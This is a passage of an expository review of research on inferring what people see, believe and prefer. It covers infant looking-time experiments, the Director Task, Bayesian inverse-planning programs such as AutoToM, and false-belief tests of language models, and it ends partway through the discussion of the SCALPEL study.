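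In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward used looking times to study how infants interpret a reach. Infants watched an actor who faced two objects, A and B, and always grasped A. The objects then swapped places, and the actor reached either for A in its new position or for B in A's old one. The infants looked longer when she reached for B, even though her arm moved just as it had before. They had apparently linked her reaching to the object rather than to its location. Baillargeon and colleagues interpret this to mean that the infants believed the actor liked A and expected her to keep liking it.

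Infants don't attribute such preferences to everything that moves. Baillargeon and colleagues report an experiment in which five-month-olds expected a self-moving box to keep approaching A, but not if a long handle stuck out from it through the side wall, so that someone outside might have been pushing it. *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication* adds that the effect depends on whether the action looks intentional and whether the same person chooses in the test. So infants seem to treat the preference as belonging to a particular individual.

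The evidence is indirect because a difference in looking time shows that infants told two events apart, but the experimenter has to infer why.

### Hiding one object from the actor

Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon added the screen in a 2007 study of 12.5-month-olds, published in *Cognition*. An actor repeatedly reached for A while B stood behind a screen. The infants could always see B. The screen was transparent for some infants, so the actor could see B too, and opaque for others, so she could not. In a third version the screen was also opaque, but the actor had put B behind it herself, so she knew it was there.

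The infants treated the woman's reaches as evidence that she preferred A when she could see B, and also when the opaque screen hid B but she had put it there herself. When the screen hid B and she had no way of knowing about it, they showed no sign of expecting her to choose A over B later. An observer who used Bayes' rule and was certain that she didn't know about B would also learn nothing from her reaches about whether she preferred A to B.

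The third version is the most informative for anyone designing a machine to do the same job, because the infants seem to have kept track of what the actor knew. A program that computed only her line of sight at each reach would treat the two opaque screens alike, and would miss a real preference whenever she remembered what was behind the screen.

Luo and Johnson (2009), in *Recognizing the role of perception in action at 6 months*, found the same pattern in infants half that age. In their first experiment, they used a large screen to hide the second object from the actor, and in their second, the actor sat with her back to it. In both, six-month-olds interpreted the actor's repeated reaches for one object as a preference only if she could detect the other.

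Younger infants already see purpose in reaching. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo (2023) tested three-month-olds who could not yet reach for things themselves. Some saw an actor reach for the same object wherever it was, and others saw her reach for the same place whatever was there. The infants learned whichever goal they had seen, but they inferred neither goal when the actor's movements were passive. Woo varied what the actor did and not what she could see, so six months is the youngest age at which hiding an object from a human actor has been shown to affect infants' judgments.

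Not everyone accepts such an early date. Ikeda, Kanakogi and Hirai (2022), in *Visual perspective-taking ability in 7- and 12-month-old infants*, wrote that it was still unknown whether infants under 12 months could work out what others see. Experiments that require infants to act, not just look, also suggest a later start. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes two in which an adult excitedly asks for a toy without naming it. She presumably wants the one that is new to her, so the infant has to work out her desire from what she has not seen. In the first, 12-month-olds who knew all three toys equally well handed over the one the adult had not seen. In the second, one toy was new to the adult and a different one was new to the infant. The 13-month-olds chose the toy new to themselves, a typical egocentric error, while 19-month-olds chose the one new to the adult.

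Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007) conclude that 14-month-olds have to engage jointly with someone to learn what she has experienced, and that just watching her perceive it isn't enough. That is hard to reconcile with the screen experiments, where younger infants only watched. The results may differ because it is easier to notice that a screen is blocking someone's view now than to remember what she saw earlier. However, infants of 12.5 months seem to have remembered that the actor who had put B behind the screen knew about it, even though she could no longer see it.

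In their second year, children also use what a person has seen when they judge that person's intentions. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, Woo (2022) showed toddlers a character who wanted a toy that moved from one box to another. Two helpers then opened one box each. If the helpers had seen the toy move, toddlers preferred the helper who opened the box it was in. If the helpers had not seen it move, toddlers preferred the one who opened the original box, even though the toy was no longer there. A program that judged the helpers only by results would have preferred the other helper in the second case.

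### Seeing or surface cues

These infants may disregard B without knowing anything about seeing, having learned only that people rarely act on things behind barriers or behind their backs. Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) describe three views on a similar question, why infants look where an adult turns her head. One is that infants have learned that a head turn predicts where something interesting will be. Another is that they have a built-in mechanism that attributes sight to anyone with open eyes. Meltzoff and Brooks favour the third, that infants learn about other people's vision partly from their own, by shutting their eyes or peering round things.

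In one experiment, some 18-month-olds wore an opaque blindfold, and others wore a trick one that looked opaque but was see-through. An adult then put on a blindfold and turned her head. Infants who had worn the trick blindfold looked where she had turned, and the others did not.

In 2011, a team based mainly in London extended the method to test what infants expect to follow from a person's seeing or not seeing something. They gave 36 infants of about 18 months five minutes' experience with one of the two kinds of blindfold, then showed them all the same video. In the video, a puppet puts a toy in the left of two boxes. A woman puts on a blindfold, and while she is wearing it, the puppet takes the toy out and leaves with it. She takes the blindfold off, two windows above the boxes light up, and she is about to reach through one of them. An eye tracker recorded which window the infants looked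 at first.

Of the 18 infants who had worn the opaque blindfold, 14 looked first at the left window, where the woman would reach if she thought the toy was still in its box. Only 6 of the 18 who had worn the trick blindfold did so. In their experience the cloth was see-through, and if the woman could see through it, she had watched the toy go and had no reason to try either box. Both groups saw the same video, so no barrier, posture or movement in it can explain why they differed. The groups differed in their own experience of the cloth, which they must have applied to her.

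The researchers left open whether the infants attributed a false belief to the woman or only understood that someone who didn't see the toy leave will act as if it were still there. The distinction hardly matters for the screen case, where an observer needs to know only that the woman can't see B and that this affects what she does. The measure is a more serious worry, because the video closely resembled one from an earlier experiment that has since failed to replicate.

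### Choices and goals

In other experiments, Luo and Baillargeon first put A on the stage alone and added B only for the test. Infants again showed no expectation about which object the actor would choose. Luo and Baillargeon proposed that the infants knew her goal was to reach A, but had no evidence of what she would do once B was available.

Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, argued that goals would be almost useless for prediction if using them required knowing the agent's preferences among the available options, because new options turn up all the time. Someone who sees one person chasing another expects the chase to go on when they run into a crowd, without knowing how the pursuer feels about everyone in it. Hernik and Southgate proposed that infants who see only repeated movement towards a lone object don't attribute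 a goal. On their account, infants need a further sign that the movement is aimed at the object, such as the agent passing up something else or taking an efficient route round an obstacle.

To test this, they showed three groups of 16 nine-month-olds an animated red block that approached a single object four times. For the first group, a wall blocked the way and the block went around it. The second group saw the same curved path without a wall, and the third saw it with a wall too short to require such a wide detour. Then the object moved to the other side, a new object appeared in its place, and the block approached one of the two.

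| What infants saw at first | Looking time when the block approached the new object | Looking time when it approached the old object | Infants who looked longer at the new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour that the wall made necessary | 10.8 seconds | 7.4 seconds | 12 of 16 |
| Same path, no wall | 5.1 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 7 of 16 |
| Same path, wall too short to need it | 7.6 seconds | 9.7 seconds | 8 of 16 |

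Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The infants in that group expected the block to keep pursuing its old target, although they had never seen it choose between two objects. Hernik and Southgate concluded that infants can predict what an agent will do without knowing its preferences. But the samples are small, and for the first two groups the researchers excluded 19 of the 51 infants they tested, for fussiness, very short looking times and other reasons.

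Three commentaries appeared in reply, including Luo and Choi's *Infants attribute to agents goals and dispositions*. Four years later, Baillargeon and colleagues also kept to the older explanation. They pointed to experiments in which an actor chose object A over object B, and a third object, C, then replaced B. Infants expected her to take A again, but had no such expectation if A had been the only object at the start. They take this to show that infants who see the actor choose A over another object think she has a lasting preference for it.

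That finding fits Hernik and Southgate's account just as well, because on their view infants learn that A is the goal from seeing it chosen over B, and they still treat A as the goal when C appears. Hernik and Southgate also acknowledge that the older account could still be right. Infants who see only one object may attribute a vague goal of approaching an object, and the necessary detour may lead them to attribute the more specific goal of approaching this one.

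The dispute doesn't call the effect of the screen into question. From where the infants sit, the actor passes over B every time, and Hernik and Southgate say this kind of selective action reveals a goal. If infants relied only on what they themselves could see, they should expect her to go for A again. On either account, they have to disregard B because the actor doesn't know about it.

But the dispute does affect how much we can conclude about preference from the experiments. A block that goes round a wall to reach A shows that it wants A enough to make the trip, but doesn't directly show whether it prefers A to an object it has never encountered. It may be reasonable to expect the block to keep pursuing A, and that is enough to predict its next move. But someone buying a present for the woman at the table needs to know which of the two objects she would rather have.

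### Replications

The best-known infant studies of false belief have replicated poorly. In the first, from 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon measured how long infants looked at a scene. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes their finding that 15-month-olds looked for less time when an actor searched where she had left an object than when she searched where it had moved in her absence. Some researchers accepted this as evidence that infants understand beliefs, while others thought a simpler kind of representation could produce the same result.

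A second line of research uses anticipatory looking, in which the experimenter stops the action just before the actor moves and records where the child looks. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked where an actor with a false belief should search. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) repeated that experiment with 160 children aged 24 to 26 months. Two of the original researchers took part, and the team followed the original videos and analysis as closely as possible. Only about half the children looked to the correct side, even when they did not need to consider the actor's beliefs. The team concluded that the procedure doesn't reliably make children predict actions, so it can't show whether they understand false beliefs.

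This weakens but doesn't refute the blindfold study, which used a similar video and the same kind of measurement. The blindfold study included only infants who had looked ahead to the correct window by the end of the practice trials, and its main evidence is a difference between two groups who watched the same film. But each group had just 18 infants, so a much larger replication would be very useful.

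ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiments together, designed new stimuli to test a simpler question, whether people look ahead differently when a character knows something than when the character does not. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The adults clearly distinguished knowledge from ignorance, but the toddlers did not do so in the way the researchers had predicted.

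Of the large studies, the one by Schuwerk and colleagues comes closest to the screen case, because both depend on ignorance. Toddlers had looked ahead correctly in pilot studies that required them to consider only a character's goal, so the task was not simply too hard for them. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reports the same kind of anticipation in a version run with 125 toddlers over home webcams. A journal had accepted the plan of the main study before the results were known, which removes the temptation to publish only successes. Baillargeon and Hernik, who disagree in the dispute about goals, are both co-authors. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether toddlers lack the ability to take ignorance into account or failed to show it in this task.

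The experiments that the screen studies build on have a better replication record. Baillargeon and colleagues report that many laboratories have replicated both Woodward's finding and the basic finding that infants expect agents to take efficient routes. The effect of the screen has less support. Luo and Johnson found it again at a younger age and with a second way of blocking the actor's view, but Luo was the first author of both that study and the original, and no independent group appears to have published a direct replication of either. It would be surprising if six-month-olds reliably did what 521 toddlers did not, although looking longer at a finished action may be easier than predicting one that has yet to happen. It is therefore plausible but not certain that infants take a chooser's view into account, while there is much less doubt that adults do.

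### Adults and the Director Task

Adults know that a screen blocks someone's view. The Director Task tests whether they use this knowledge in time when following instructions. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) used it in *Taking perspective in conversation*. A director and a listener sit on opposite sides of an upright grid of pigeonholes containing everyday objects, and the director tells the listener which objects to move. Most of the holes are open at both ends, but a few are closed on the director's side, so only the listener can see what is inside.

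Suppose the grid holds three candles of different sizes, and the smallest is in a hole with a back, which hides it from the director. The director asks for the small candle. She can see only the other two, so she must mean the smaller of those, which is the middle-sized candle to the listener. A listener who forgets the director's view will reach for the smallest of the three. As in the screen case, the listener has to infer which object someone wants from behaviour that depends on what she can see, but here the behaviour is a request instead of a reach.

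Keysar and colleagues tracked listeners' eyes and found that listeners considered objects the director could not see, even though she could hardly have been asking for them. In *Perspective taking in children and adults*, Epley, Morewedge and Keysar (2004) found that young children reached for an object hidden from the director more often than adults did. Both groups were equally quick to look at the hidden object, but adults were faster to correct themselves and look at the one the director meant. These results suggest that adults still make an egocentric first guess but are better than children at revising it.

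Success in this task is harder to interpret than failure. A listener could succeed by ignoring every hole with a back, without considering the director, just as an infant might disregard whatever is behind a barrier. But the adults in this task could see the backs of the holes and still sometimes acted as if the director shared their view. An observer can therefore know what a chooser sees and fail to use that knowledge when working out what she wants. Researchers have since given versions of the task to AI models.

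The Director Task also has a correct answer, which the infant experiments lack. The actor who reaches for A follows a script, and nobody asks whether she prefers it, so those experiments measure which preference infants attribute to her but can't show that they are right. The director does want a particular candle, so a listener who goes by his own view picks the wrong one.

The listener misunderstands "the small candle" because the experimenters put a smaller one where only he could see it. When two people look at the same table from similar positions, the phrase usually means the same thing to both. Keysar and colleagues argue that this makes starting from one's own view a useful shortcut, though one that causes systematic errors. So people can often infer what someone wants without working out what that person sees. How often the shortcut fails outside the laboratory depends on how often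 people's views differ in a way that matters, which this task can't measure because it was built entirely around such differences.

People's errors in the task also don't necessarily carry over to machines. A listener has a few seconds to interpret one request, whereas a company may have records of millions of choices by people who could see different things. But people can draw on their own experience of perceiving, which a program trained on records of behaviour lacks. The infants in the blindfold study could work out what the woman had missed because they had worn the same blindfold themselves.

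## Programs that infer beliefs and preferences together

A programmer can give a program an explicit model of how people see, form beliefs and plan. The program can then use this model to infer the beliefs and preferences that would best explain someone's actions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this method, Bayesian inverse planning, as an account of how people understand each other's actions. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), they used it to infer beliefs and desires jointly.

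### Running the model backwards

The program starts with a set of imaginary people, each with particular preferences and beliefs. For each one, it calculates what that person would see, how their beliefs would change, and how likely they would be to take each action. It then raises the probability of the imaginary people who would probably have done what the real person did, and lowers the probability of those who would rarely have done it. To infer how likely the real person is to have a given preference, the program adds up the probabilities of all the imaginary people who have it, whatever they believe.

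Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman give a good example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. A woman can reach a vegetarian café by a short route or by a longer one that passes a noodle shop, which is closed. She takes the longer route, walks past the noodle shop and eats at the café. The problem is to infer whether she prefers the café or the noodle shop.

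Some invented numbers show how a program would answer. Suppose her favourite meal is worth 5 to her and the other is worth 3. Walking to the café costs 1 by the short way and 2 by the long way, and walking to the noodle shop costs 1. If she likes noodles best and thinks the shop is open, she expects $5-1=4$ from setting out on the long way and $3-1=2$ from the short way. With $\beta=1$, the choice formula gives her an 88% chance of going the long way. In every other case the long way is worse than the short way by 1, and the chance is 27%. If the four combinations were equally likely at the start, the program ends up with these probabilities:

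| Her favourite | What she believes about the noodle shop | Chance that she takes the long way | Probability after she takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | Open | 88% | 52% |
| Noodles | Closed | 27% | 16% |
| Café | Open | 27% | 16% |
| Café | Closed | 27% | 16% |

The program therefore assigns a 68% probability to her preferring noodles, although she ate at the café. If it were told that she had thought the shop was open, the probability would be 77%. If it were told that she had heard about the closure, the probability would stay at its starting value of 50%, because she would not have expected to get noodles and her route would be no evidence of whether she prefers them.

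### Temptation as a rival explanation

Evans and colleagues gave their imaginary people weakness of will as well as false beliefs. Each of them has a probability $p(s)$ for every state $s$ of the neighbourhood, such as the noodle shop being open, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation $o$. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

$$\mathrm{EU}[a]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p(s\mid o)}\left[\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EU}[a']\right]\right]$$

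The outer average uses the person's own updated beliefs, not the facts. $U(s,a)$ is what the action is worth in state $s$, $d$ is how far in the future it is, and $a'$ is the action the person expects to take next. The constant $k$ sets how steeply they discount the future. The person then picks an action by the usual noisily rational rule.

Dividing by $1+kd$ is called hyperbolic discounting, and people who discount this way change their minds as rewards get closer. With $k=1$ and delays in days, \$100 today is worth 100 and \$110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the \$100. Thirty days earlier, the same two sums are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the \$110 but abandons the plan when the day comes. Evans and colleagues call someone who doesn't foresee this change "Naive" and someone who does "Sophisticated". In their example, the short way to a café runs past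 a donut store. A Naive person who prefers the café takes the short way and ends up with a donut, while a Sophisticated one takes the long way to avoid the temptation.

The long walk past the closed noodle shop has at least three explanations. The walker may be avoiding donuts, may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed, or may choose somewhat randomly. The program compares all of these at once by searching over initial beliefs, utilities, discount rate, randomness and whether the person is Naive, Sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. Its results match the simple example above. If walkers strongly believe that the shop is open, the walk is most plausible when they like noodles a great deal. Without that strong belief, how much they like noodles doesn't affect how plausible the walk is.

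### Comparing the program with human judges

In the most relevant of the paper's three experiments, described earlier, people explained a walk without knowing the walker's tastes or whether the walker's information was accurate. Forty people saw the long walk past the closed noodle shop. Another 31 saw a walk that took the short way toward the café and ended at the second donut store, although the first store was nearer to the start.

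Some people also mentioned temptation, besides ignorance, a false belief and a plain preference. Few of the explanations people gave fell outside these four kinds. Evans and colleagues translated each kind into a condition on the program's imaginary people. For example, a person counted as not knowing that the nearer donut store was open if they gave that a probability below 0.15, and as falsely believing that the noodle shop was open if they gave that a probability above 0.85. Evans and colleagues then computed how probable the walk was under each condition. For both walks, the program and the people agreed on which three explanations scored highest, and both favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation. The program gives temptation a low score because it requires a narrow range of tastes. A person tempted by donuts on the way to the café must like the café more than donuts,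 but not so much more that they would walk on.

This is modest evidence that the program reasons as people do, because agreeing on the top three of four just means agreeing on which comes last. For each walk, that would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

In a separate experiment, another 120 people were told that the walker had accurate knowledge and were shown two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. This suggests that judges' explanations depend on what they know about the walker's beliefs, but the earlier trips also differed between the two experiments, so the change can't be attributed to beliefs alone.

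In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone eat at the donut store twice and at the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, whereas a version that didn't allow for changes of mind inferred a preference for donuts. Of the 50 people, 27 (54%) chose the café. That is hard to tell from an even split, but it shows that many people don't simply count choices.

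Like the infant experiments, all three lack a correct answer, because the walkers are drawings and have no preferences. Evans and colleagues say later work should prioritise finding a standard other than people's judgements.

### Food trucks and lines of sight

The food-truck experiments share this limitation, but they vary what the chooser can see. Baker and colleagues wrote a program that computes the region the hungry student can see from each position, given the buildings that block his view. If a parking spot lies in that region, he learns which truck is there; otherwise he keeps the belief he had. The program treats every step as a small loss to him, so he makes a detour only if he hopes to gain something by it.

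They compared this program with three simpler ones. TrueBelief assumes that the student always knows where the trucks are. NoCost assumes that walking takes no effort. MotionHeuristic has no model of a mind and predicts people's ratings from how the student moves towards or away from each truck, using weights fitted to those ratings.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched the student walk and rated how much he liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The analysis covers 73 scenes, with different buildings, starting points, trucks and paths. In the second experiment, the judges couldn't see where three food carts stood, but knew which food the walker liked best and that his two favourite carts might be closed. They had to infer each cart's position from his path. In one scene, the walker looked at the north spot, went on until he could see the west one, and then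 returned to the north. Nearly everyone concluded that his second favourite was in the north and his favourite in the west, presumably closed.

The table gives the correlation between each program's answers and the average human judgement, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Program | What he likes | What he believed | Where the hidden carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
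| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The first column is the most direct evidence on whether an observer can infer preferences correctly without inferring beliefs. TrueBelief did worse than the full model, but a score of 0.72 is still useful. In many scenes the student goes to a truck he can see, so his beliefs hardly matter. TrueBelief has trouble when he walks round the building and comes back, because someone who knew what was there would have had no reason to look. Baker and colleagues designed their scenes to include many such detours, so the gap between the two programs could be smaller in ordinary life.

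MotionHeuristic, which relies on learned cues, matched people's judgements about beliefs almost as well as the full model, but was the worst of the four models on desires. Its predictions about beliefs also fell into two clusters, while people's answers were more graded. So learned cues can do well on one question about a person and badly on another that depends on the same facts.

The 73 scenes are weaker evidence than 73 independent tests would be, because they fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and returns", and people's ratings of desire depended almost entirely on the type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the full model's predictions for single scenes had almost no correlation with those ratings (0.07). For beliefs the correlation was 0.28, so the model did capture some of the finer effects of geometry on what people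 thought the student believed.

### Mistaken ideas about the controls

Someone can see everything in front of them and still be wrong about what their actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied users who misunderstand a machine's controls. Suppose a user presses the left button to go left, but the button moves them down. An observer who assumes that the user knows the controls will infer that the user wants to go down.

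The method has two stages. In the first stage, users perform tasks whose goals the program already knows, and the program looks for a mistaken set of rules under which their actions would have been close to optimal. For instance, the rules might say that the left button goes left when it actually doesn't. In the second stage, the program uses those fixed rules to infer what the users want in new tasks.

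One known task isn't enough for the first stage, because the program could explain any behaviour by supposing that the user expects every button to lead straight to the target. Tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same mistaken rules must explain the user's behaviour in all of them. Assuming that the user's idea of the controls is not too far from the truth can also help. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm could in principle work without known goals, but that this usually made the correct rules too hard to find. This is a practical example of a problem from decision theory, where different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choices.

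One experiment tested the effect on preferences with a simulated user moving around a seven-by-seven grid with scrambled controls. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the user knows the real controls, learned the wrong rewards. It recovered accurate rewards when it used the user's mistaken rules, inferred in the first stage. A program that estimated rewards and rules at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Each method's score was the true reward a new agent would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, which is a good measure of the harm a wrong inference does.

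Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and colleagues also used. Each had to land a craft between two flags in 45 rounds with the program's help and 45 without. Players acted as if they underestimated gravity, and often crashed. The program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. To help, it worked out where each key press would have taken the craft in the slower game, then fired whichever engine would bring the real craft closest to that position.

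Players then landed successfully far more often ($F(1,11)=109.58$) and crashed far less often ($F(1,11)=126.33$), with $p<0.0001$ for both in an analysis of variance. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Players also made 84 actions a minute, up from 18.

The program's help suggests that it had found something true about the players, though nobody could check their real beliefs. But the assisted craft also flew 30% slower on average, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the pilot believes. The human study also didn't test whether the program could infer preferences, since everyone was trying to land between the flags. The evidence that ignoring mistaken beliefs leads a program to infer the wrong rewards comes from the simulated user.

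### Looking for the light or liking it

People often act to see better. They turn on a lamp, walk to a signpost or lean round a screen, and an observer who overlooks the reason may conclude that they value the lamp or the signpost itself. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) describe a precise version of this mistake in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*.

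A simulated agent must walk across a room to a target. It senses its own position with an error that grows with its distance from a light, so it pays to go to the light first and then to the target. The agent tries to keep the following total low:

$$(\mathbf{x}_T-\mathbf{p})^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u}_t^2+c\,(x_{t,1}-5)^2\right]$$

$\mathbf{x}_T$ is where the agent ends up, $\mathbf{p}$ is the target, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the effort at step $t$. The agent's horizontal position is $x_{t,1}$, and the light is at 5. The constant $c$ measures how much the agent likes being near the light for its own sake, and the constant $\sigma$ governs how blurred its view gets in the dark. Either a high $c$ or a high $\sigma$ sends the agent towards the light.

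Straub and colleagues simulated 100 walks by an agent with $c=0$ and $\sigma=0.2$, which did not like the light but needed it to see. Their program recovered values close to both from the walks alone. A standard method that did not model the agent's limited view found the right target but attributed the detour to a desire to be on the lit side of the room. A designer who relied on that method might add lamps for the agent to enjoy but put the target somewhere dark, where the agent would have trouble seeing.

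The program can separate the two because it keeps track of what the agent probably believes. The observer sees only the path, not what the agent sensed or which movements it commanded, so the agent's next position depends on its whole history through a belief the observer can't see. Position and belief together determine what happens next, apart from random noise. The program therefore tracks a range of possible beliefs, updates it each time the agent moves, and calculates how probable the next move was. It repeats this for different values of $c$, $\sigma$ and the other constants until it finds those that make the whole path most probable.

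Straub and colleagues tested the program on four other tasks: reaching with an arm, walking to a target, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The program estimated how much the agent cared about effort and about its final speed, as well as the noise in its senses and movements. For each task, they simulated 50 paths for each of 100 settings of these constants. The median error was between 11% and 41% of the true value, compared with 93% to 382% for the standard method. The errors in preferences alone were smaller, since these figures include the noise constants, which the standard method estimated especially badly.

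The test involved no people, only simulated agents that behaved as the program assumes agents behave, so the conditions were as favourable to the program as possible. The result is still more informative than the comparisons with human judges, because the true preferences are known and the method that ignored perception inferred one of them incorrectly.

### What the programmer has to supply

All these programs need someone to list the possibilities in advance. Baker and colleagues gave their program only three trucks and two parking spots, so it can't conclude that the student turned back because he had forgotten his wallet. They also left five of their original 78 scenes out of the analysis because no rational student would have walked that way. Reddy and colleagues described a user's mistaken idea of the controls with at most seven numbers in their continuous tasks, and wrote that using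 more would require better ways to rule out false solutions. Straub and colleagues warn that their approximation will probably fail for beliefs with several peaks, such as the belief that one's keys are either in the kitchen or in the car.

Longer lists quickly increase the computation required. With ten possible values for each of five properties, there are 100,000 imaginary people, and the program must work out a plan for each one. Each plan has to cover every belief the person might come to hold along the way. Baker and colleagues point out that finding the best plan under partial observability is intractable in general, though approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states. They also suggest a procedure that needs less computation, which alternates between estimating desires from the current guess about beliefs and estimating beliefs from the current guess about desires.

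These programs need a prior over beliefs, however much computing power they have. In the noodle example, the program assigned a 50% prior probability to the woman thinking the shop was open, and inferred a 68% probability that she prefers noodles. That result would be 75% with a prior of 90%, and 55% with a prior of 10%. Evans and colleagues used uniform priors, which are convenient, but there is no particular reason to think they describe real people.

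An observer who can work out what a person sees has a better source for this prior. If a sign saying the noodle shop was closed was in plain view from the woman's door, the program can almost rule out, before she takes a step, that she thought the shop was open. Because this evidence doesn't come from her choices, it can distinguish between explanations that fit her choices equally well. Baker and colleagues' program gets much of its information this way.

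### Using a language model to build the model

Recent systems use language models to generate possibilities that no programmer has listed. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes a story and a question about someone's mind, and builds a new model of that person for each question. A language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) first extracts what happened and proposes the smallest set of mental variables that seems necessary. It then proposes a few possible values for each variable and estimates how likely each step is, such as how likely someone with a certain belief and goal would be to act as they did. The program discards implausible values and combines the estimates for the rest using Bayes' rule.

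If the answer is too uncertain, the program changes the model. It scores a model $M$ for a question $q$ as

$$U(M,q)=-H-\alpha|M|$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answer, which is zero if the program gives one option all the probability and 0.693 if it splits the probability evenly between two. $|M|$ is the number of mental variables, and $\alpha$ is a small penalty for each. The program adds a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about another person's mind if this raises the score. If no addition raises the score enough, the program includes an earlier moment of the story.

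In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The program's first model included only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believed, and it gave a 50% probability that she believed they were fresh. The program therefore added her actions and goals, since a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses she knew were damaged.

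Over five sets of test questions, the program averaged 80.9% correct, against 63.4% for GPT-4o on its own. The gain was largest on questions about people's goals and beliefs in household videos, from 44.0% to 75.5%, and smallest on short stories like Kavya's, from 82.4% to 86.9%. Hand-specified models did only slightly better than the program, at 82.7%. A fuller model of a person isn't always an improvement. A variant that always included beliefs and observations did well on the household questions but poorly on some others, and it needed far more computation.

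Zhang and colleagues presented a later version at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It also outperformed models trained to reason at length, and they used it to help a simulated person with tasks. Their published code applies it to food-truck scenes as well. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of how much the strongest models of 2026 would gain from the same method.

The language model lists the hypotheses, so its mistakes can affect the program's inferences. Zhang and colleagues report that it sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar. Each question also requires many calls to the model, so it helps to discard far-fetched values early. Without that step, the program used 53% more text for about the same accuracy.

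The scoring rule could also mislead the program in the screen case. Suppose the language model leaves what the woman can see out of its first proposal. After one choice of A, with the numbers used earlier, the program assigns a 90% probability to her preferring A. Adding the possibility that a screen hides B would lower this to 63%. Since the rule rewards certainty, the program would reject the addition and look at her earlier choices instead, and after five of them the probability would be 99.998%. The program would avoid this error only if the language model included what she can see from the start.

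## Tests of language models on what story characters saw and believe

Since 2023, researchers have directly tested whether language models can work out what a person has seen and therefore believes, mostly with short stories in which a character doesn't know something the reader knows.

### The popcorn bag

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 false-belief tasks to several language models. The original 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, can't see inside and reads the label. The model then completes the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

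Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story so that Sam had no reason to expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 still chose "chocolate", with a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a trusted friend had told her to ignore the label, and 87% even when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake in a version of the Sally-Anne task, in which Mark moves a cat from one container to another while John is out. When Ullman made both containers transparent, GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 94% that John, on returning, would think the cat was still where he had left it.

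Ullman compares this to a machine that gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails at 213 × 261. Nobody would score it 99% for multiplication, because the failure suggests it had memorised answers.

Most of these questions ask what a character believes or where the character will look, so they test belief attribution rather than preference inference. The popcorn story has one prompt about a preference. Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and the model has to say what she loves eating. The right answer depends on what she thinks is in the bag. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 gave popcorn 58% and chocolate 36%, favouring the right preference even though it assigned almost all the probability to the wrong belief. This is weak evidence of understanding, because in an earlier version of the test, an extra space that Ullman had typed before one sentence was enough to make chocolate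 the likelier answer.

Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that GPT-3.5 might not understand transparency. But Kosinski also made the test much harder in a revised version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). Each task now had a false-belief story and three variants in which the character knows the truth, for example because Sam looks inside the bag. Four more stories were the same except that the popcorn and the chocolate were swapped. A model passed a task only if it correctly answered two questions about each of the eight stories, so a model that always assumed the character was wrong would fail. The score of the last GPT-3 model fell from 90% to 20%, but GPT-4 still solved 75% of the tasks.

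Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested whether transparency was the problem. In their example, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They added one missing step of reasoning at a time to 14 such stories and ran each version 20 times. Guessing would be right half the time.

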